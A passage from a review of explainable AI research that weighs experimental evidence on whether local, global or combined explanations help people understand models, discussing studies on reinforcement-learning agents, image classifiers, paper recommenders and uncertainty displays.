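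Designers also disagree about which explanation to show first. Explain-ML begins with the whole model, while the analysis of Ronaldo's value begins with one prediction. None of the studies of these tools compared the two orders. Starting with the whole model gives users a standard for judging whether a case is unusual. Starting with a case may suit beginners, if the pattern in Gamut's small study is real. It also suits people who came with a question about one decision. A conversational tool lets users set the order with their first question, which works only if they know what to ask.

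Users need time and attention to take in both kinds of explanation. Of the 21 people who commented on possible problems in the study of kidney injury, 15 mentioned the extra analysis and the risk of overload. Some of SHAPRap's users also felt overwhelmed, even with only seven features. Gamut's waterfall charts become harder to read as features are added. The largest model in its tests had 36 features, while the Colorado child-protection model had 461, and that model's users had five to ten minutes per case. Hiding explanations until users ask for them reduces clutter but makes a warning easier to miss.

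The hardest problem may be handling views that conflict. With the changed loan score, this happens for the applicant who earns 45 thousand and has missed three payments. The partial dependence curve shows that this income raises the average score by 10 points. The applicant's SHAP value for income is +5. The applicant's own curve is flat, because anyone with three missed payments scores 30 whatever they earn. All three are correct, but they measure different things, so a dashboard that shows them side by side could easily look broken.

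Users may also fail to notice when explanations conflict. Hohman and colleagues cite an earlier study of a fraud detection team whose members were unaware that different explanation methods disagreed and were eager to trust whichever one they saw. TalkToModel avoids showing disagreement by selecting the most accurate explanations, so the user never learns that another method gave a different answer.

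Showing interactions separately would resolve the conflict in the loan example, because the main effects would match the partial dependence curves and the interaction would account for the rest. TalkToModel can report interactions, but only if the user thinks to ask. Hohman and colleagues left them out of Gamut and called displaying them an open design challenge, since each interaction between two features needs a surface instead of a line.

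## What experiments show when people are given one kind or both

Only a few experiments have compared local, global and combined explanations, and none shows that people generally do better with both. In the most complete comparison, the local explanation helped more than the global one, and having both gave no clear overall advantage.

A fair test would randomly assign people to get a local explanation, a global one, both or neither. Everyone would do a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting the model's output for a new case or finding its mistakes. The group with neither would show how well people do unaided, and comparing the group with both to the groups with one would show whether the second kind adds anything. The Gamut study had no comparison group. Ratings alone are not enough, because people can feel that they understand a model when they don't, as some of SHAPRap's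 users did.

Few experiments compare giving people one kind of explanation with giving them both. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found tests with people in only 0.7% of the papers they collected, although their keyword search may have missed some. It is also hard to give people only local explanations, because researchers have to choose which cases to show, and a well-chosen set gives people some information about the whole model. The closest studies therefore compare randomly chosen cases with cases chosen to be informative.

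### Working out a program's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments of this kind. They used reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents drove a car on a simulated highway, and others played the video game Pacman. The researchers gave the agents different priorities by changing the rewards. For example, an agent called Fast and Furious earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-most lane. Participants had to work out what each agent's priorities were.

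The local explanation was reward decomposition, which splits the agent's predicted reward by type:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward, now and later, that the agent predicts if it takes action a in situation s, and Q_c(s, a) is the part that comes from reward type c. Suppose the agent predicts that speeding up will earn 6 points for speed and 1 for lane changes, while changing lanes will earn 2 and 4. It speeds up because 7 is more than 6, and a bar chart of the four numbers shows that the points for speed decided the choice. The explanation is faithful because the agent chooses by adding up these parts and comparing the totals.

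The global explanation was HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects the scenes in which the agent's choice matters most. For the driving agents, these were scenes with a large gap between the predicted rewards of the best and worst actions. The gap is small on an empty road, where one action may be about as good as another. Like submodular pick for LIME, HIGHLIGHTS represents the whole model by a few cases.

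There were four groups:

- The baseline group saw random scenes.
- The global group saw scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS.
- The local group saw random scenes with reward bars.
- The combined group saw the selected scenes with reward bars.

After the researchers excluded careless participants, 127 people remained in the driving experiment and 159 in the Pacman experiment. The driving participants saw eight scenes for each of four agents, and the Pacman participants saw five scenes for each of three agents. For each pair of goals, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent preferred or that it had no preference.

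The reward bars clearly helped. The local group did better than the global group with both the driving agents (p = 0.017) and the Pacman agents (p < 0.001), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The selected scenes were better than random ones only for Pacman. The combined group did not do significantly better overall than the local group in either experiment.

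Septon and colleagues suggest that the global explanation still helped when an agent's priorities were close together. They give success rates for two such agents:

| Group | Fast and Furious (driving) | Blue Ghost (Pacman) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18% | 12% |
| Global | 26% | 30% |
| Local | 44% | 20% |
| Combined | 55% | 31% |

These results are weak evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation. For Fast and Furious, the 95% confidence intervals of the local group (34% to 54%) and the combined group (41% to 69%) overlap considerably. For the Blue Ghost agent, which preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, the global group did as well as the combined group, so the reward bars added almost nothing. The selected scenes made people less likely to be misled about this agent, but even the combined group did no better than random guessing among the three possible answers to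 each question.

The groups without reward bars watched short videos, while the groups with bars saw still images because the bars take time to read. This difference makes the results harder to interpret, since the combined group lost some of what made the selected scenes useful. For example, one person who watched the videos worked out an agent's priorities by noticing that it ate a power pill and then turned around, which a still image cannot show. A better way of combining the explanations might have had a larger effect.

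The task also suited the reward bars unusually well, because participants had to say which rewards an agent prioritized, and the bars displayed the predicted rewards. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the choice of scenes mattered less.

### A less helpful local explanation

An earlier experiment with Pacman agents had nearly the opposite result. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, also compared random scenes with selected ones, but their local explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's action. The 134 participants described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pills. They also chose which of two agents they would prefer to play for them.

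People who saw the selected scenes did better on both tasks than people who saw random ones. Adding saliency maps helped them identify some of the information an agent relied on, but in most cases did not significantly improve their performance.

The most likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that saliency maps are harder to interpret than reward bars. A map that highlights a ghost does not show whether Pacman is chasing it or running away. Septon and colleagues also point out that details are harder to see in a video, and that a saliency map, which researchers calculate after training, may not be faithful to the agent. The studies also used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But a 2019 experiment by Anderson and colleagues included both kinds of local explanation and, according to Huber and colleagues, found a significant benefit from reward decomposition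 and a weaker, uncertain one from saliency maps.

Later researchers have sometimes overstated the evidence for combining explanations. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues cite Huber and colleagues as finding that people did best with both local and global explanations. But Huber and colleagues describe the benefit of adding the local explanation as mixed, and they had no group that saw only local explanations.

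### From game-playing agents to models that score people

These results carry over only partly to models that decide about loans or medical treatment. A credit model has no rewards to split up. The closest equivalent to the reward bars is each feature's contribution in an additive model, which is also part of the model's own calculation. SHAP values for a model with interactions can be zero even when a feature matters, so the success of reward bars does not mean that SHAP values would work equally well.

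The participants saw explanations of several scenes and answered questions about the agent's general priorities, whereas a refused loan applicant usually sees one explanation and wants to know about one decision. The experiments are more relevant to an auditor who reads a few files to work out what a lender rewards. The result is encouraging for the auditor, because people who saw accurate local explanations of random scenes learned something about the agent as a whole.

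Both studies recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They may try less hard than people who use a model in their jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found nine studies in which people trusted an AI system's recommendations too readily, and five of those studies used Mechanical Turk. Four other studies, all of which tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, found no such problem.

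In 2019, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues tested explanations of a model that predicts whether someone will reoffend. According to Radensky and colleagues, local explanations were more helpful for judging fairness case by case, while people found global explanations more useful for understanding the model. This gives some support to the view that each kind suits a different purpose, although finding an explanation useful does not show that people understood the model better.

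### Predicting what a model will do

If people learn how a model works from local explanations, they should be able to predict what it will do with new cases. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether a neural network that recognises objects would detect a cat (in half of the cases, a horse).

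To help participants, the researchers showed them 12 similar photographs for each new one, along with the network's results. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected an animal that was not there in the other three. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, so participants had to generalise from the examples.

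Participants with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four in which it was wrong. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, well above either group's average, although participants did not know the proportions.

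Participants found the network's mistakes especially hard to predict. Across both groups, they were right about 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly detected the animal, but only 46.9% of those in which it detected one that was not there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be correct about two-thirds of the time, but it was correct for only six of the 14 photographs. The researchers had deliberately included many mistakes, so people would not necessarily overestimate the network as much in ordinary use.

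The maps did change which features participants thought the network used. Of the features named by participants who had seen maps, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. Participants without maps more often mentioned general properties, such as the background or the colours. If the network relies on contrast or lighting, a map may therefore draw people's attention away from the real cause.

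Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps need a global explanation alongside them, such as a measure of how much the presence of a nose generally affects whether the network detects a cat. Their experiment shows that one kind of local explanation taught people little about a model. Adding a global explanation is a reasonable proposal, but they did not test whether it would solve the problem.

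### Finding mistakes in recommendations

Radensky and colleagues compared local, global and combined explanations in software that recommends computer science papers. It uses a linear model, which gives each word or two-word phrase a weight. The global explanation listed the 80 terms with the most positive weights, and the local explanation listed the two to four terms that contributed most to recommending a particular paper. (To add variety, the software chose the local terms partly at random.)

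In the first experiment, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving their own recommendations. Half tried the local and the global explanation in turn, and the other half had both together. People with both were more confident that they could explain how the recommendations should change than people using the global explanation alone (p = 0.015) or the local one alone (p = 0.030). Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With more than 20 comparisons, about one would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

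The second experiment gave another 30 participants tasks with right answers. The researchers prepared recommendations on two topics and asked participants to find irrelevant papers among six recommendations. Participants also predicted how the software would rank three more papers. This tested whether they could recognise a relevant paper that the software would wrongly place last. The groups did not differ significantly on either task. People given both explanations were also not significantly more confident that they could explain how to improve the recommendations, so the second experiment did not replicate the main result of the first.

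Radensky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that providing both "ensures users reach the best understanding" of how the recommendations can improve. The evidence does not support such a strong claim. The first experiment measured confidence, not understanding. In the second, the researchers asked participants to explain to a software developer what needed to change, but discarded the answers because people had misunderstood the question.

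The experiment's task may also have been too easy to show a benefit. Researchers are used to judging papers by their titles and abstracts, and may notice an irrelevant paper without an explanation. Doctors and lenders usually cannot spot a wrong prediction so easily. Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so they cannot show whether any of the explanations helped.

### When global explanations help people decide

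The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* proposes a reason why global explanations help in some experiments and not in others. In two of the four studies it contrasts, by Wang and Yin (2021) and by Dodge and colleagues, global explanations helped people understand the model. In the other two, by Lai and colleagues (2022) and by Ahn and colleagues (2024), they added to people's workload without improving their performance.

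According to the survey, the difference depends on whether people can check the source material themselves. They can tell whether an online comment breaks the rules by reading it, but they have no similar way to check a prediction that someone will reoffend.

This is plausible, but four studies are not enough to establish it, and the survey describes them inconsistently. It cites Wang and Yin as evidence that global explanations help, but elsewhere as finding that they had no effect. It also attributes the lack of benefit in the study by Ahn and colleagues to people being able to read the source text, but its table of studies lists that task as using structured data. Without that study, only the one by Lai and colleagues, on moderating online content, fits the proposed reason why global explanations fail to help.

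The proposal also applies better to some tasks than to others. Seeing the source helps people check a model's answer, but not necessarily predict what the model will do next. Participants in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues could see whether a photograph showed a cat, but could not reliably tell whether the network would detect it. The survey recommends global explanations for text and images too, so that users know what a system can find and what it is likely to miss. A moderator needs this information when reading only the comments that a system flags, but may not need it when reading every comment.

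### Trust and satisfaction

An explanation can increase trust without improving people's judgement. Ideally, it should help them trust a good model more than a bad one, which researchers call trust calibration. Huber and colleagues measured this by asking people which agent they would choose to play for them. Seeing the selected scenes improved their choices, but adding saliency maps mostly did not.

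Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested a display that combines both kinds of explanation for models that recognise handwritten digits. The global part is a map of the whole dataset, coloured to show where the model is uncertain, and the local part shows individual digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain". Of the 196 participants, 96 saw only accuracy figures and 100 also saw this display.

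The second group compared two models with identical accuracy figures. One had few uncertain cases, and the digits it labelled as uncertain were badly written. The other had many uncertain cases, and its labels made less sense. People trusted the first model more, by about half a standard deviation (a medium-sized effect). The display therefore helped them distinguish between models with the same accuracy figures.

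The experiment cannot show whether people needed both parts of the display, because both pointed to the same model. When asked what they had based their trust on, 36 people said the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 said the individual digits and their labels. Newen and colleagues take this as a sign that combining the two makes an explanation clearer. The answers do show that people differ in what they use, but each group might have reached the same conclusion with only one part.

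The display did not make people more satisfied with the explanation (p = 0.248) or more trusting of it (p = 0.933) than accuracy figures alone did. People who saw the display scored slightly higher on a separate mistrust scale. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above their threshold of 0.05. Some participants found the background colours confusing, so the result may reflect this particular design more than the idea of combining explanations.

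Satisfaction is also a poor measure of how much people have learned. In the driving experiment by Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. In the Pacman experiment, the local, global and combined groups gave almost the same satisfaction ratings, between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, although the groups with reward bars answered more questions correctly.

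People can also disagree widely about the same explanation. The data protection experts surveyed by State and colleagues gave LORE's rule-based explanations ratings from not at all helpful to very helpful, a range that an average would hide.

### Time and effort

Having both kinds of explanation can slow people down. In Radensky and colleagues' second experiment, people with both took longer to find irrelevant papers than people with only the global explanation (p = 0.020) or only the local one (p = 0.045). They were also slower at the ranking task than people with only the global explanation (p = 0.018). The extra time did not make them more accurate.

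The global explanation may have been quick to use because it made one mistake easy to see. When recommending papers about misinformation on social media, the software had learned to favour papers about the coronavirus. The global explanation's list of important terms included "covid", which showed why the software would rank other relevant papers too low. Someone with only local explanations had to compare several papers to notice the pattern.

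The differences in speed appeared for only this topic, one of two, and only 22 people worked on it. The researchers had not planned to analyse speed and did not correct for multiple comparisons. For the other topic, educational technology for diverse users, the software had overlooked papers about gender. The global list could reveal this only through missing relevant terms, which are harder to notice. In a follow-up with time limits, no kind of explanation clearly made people better at finding mistakes.

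Providing an explanation also does not guarantee that people will use it, and they may pay less attention to one kind when they have the other. Participants with only local explanations opened them 9.3 times on average, compared with 2.7 times for participants with both kinds. Part of the difference may be due to the design, because participants with both could open only one local explanation at a time.

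Explanations might be easier to take in one after another. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining AI Without Code*, using DashAI, free software for building models without programming. DashAI offers two global explanations, permutation importance and partial dependence, and a local one, SHAP values. Ten beginners and ten machine-learning experts took part. Half of each group created and examined the explanations one at a time, and the other half worked with all three together.

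Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (p = 0.38). With only ten people in each, the study could have missed anything but a large difference. Satisfaction also does not show which arrangement takes less effort or leads to better understanding. Everyone had both kinds of explanation, so the study cannot show whether either kind would have been enough on its own.

All 20 participants managed to create and analyse the permutation importance chart, 18 managed the partial dependence plot and 16 managed the SHAP explanation. SHAP, the only local explanation, was therefore the hardest to use, although a difference of a few people could easily be due to chance. The software may also have contributed, since users had to choose a case before they could explain it. Beginners tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts, who more often found them incomplete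 or lacking in detail. Abarca and colleagues report that the explanations made the model seem more predictable and increased people's confidence, but nobody used the software without explanations, so there is nothing to compare these ratings with.
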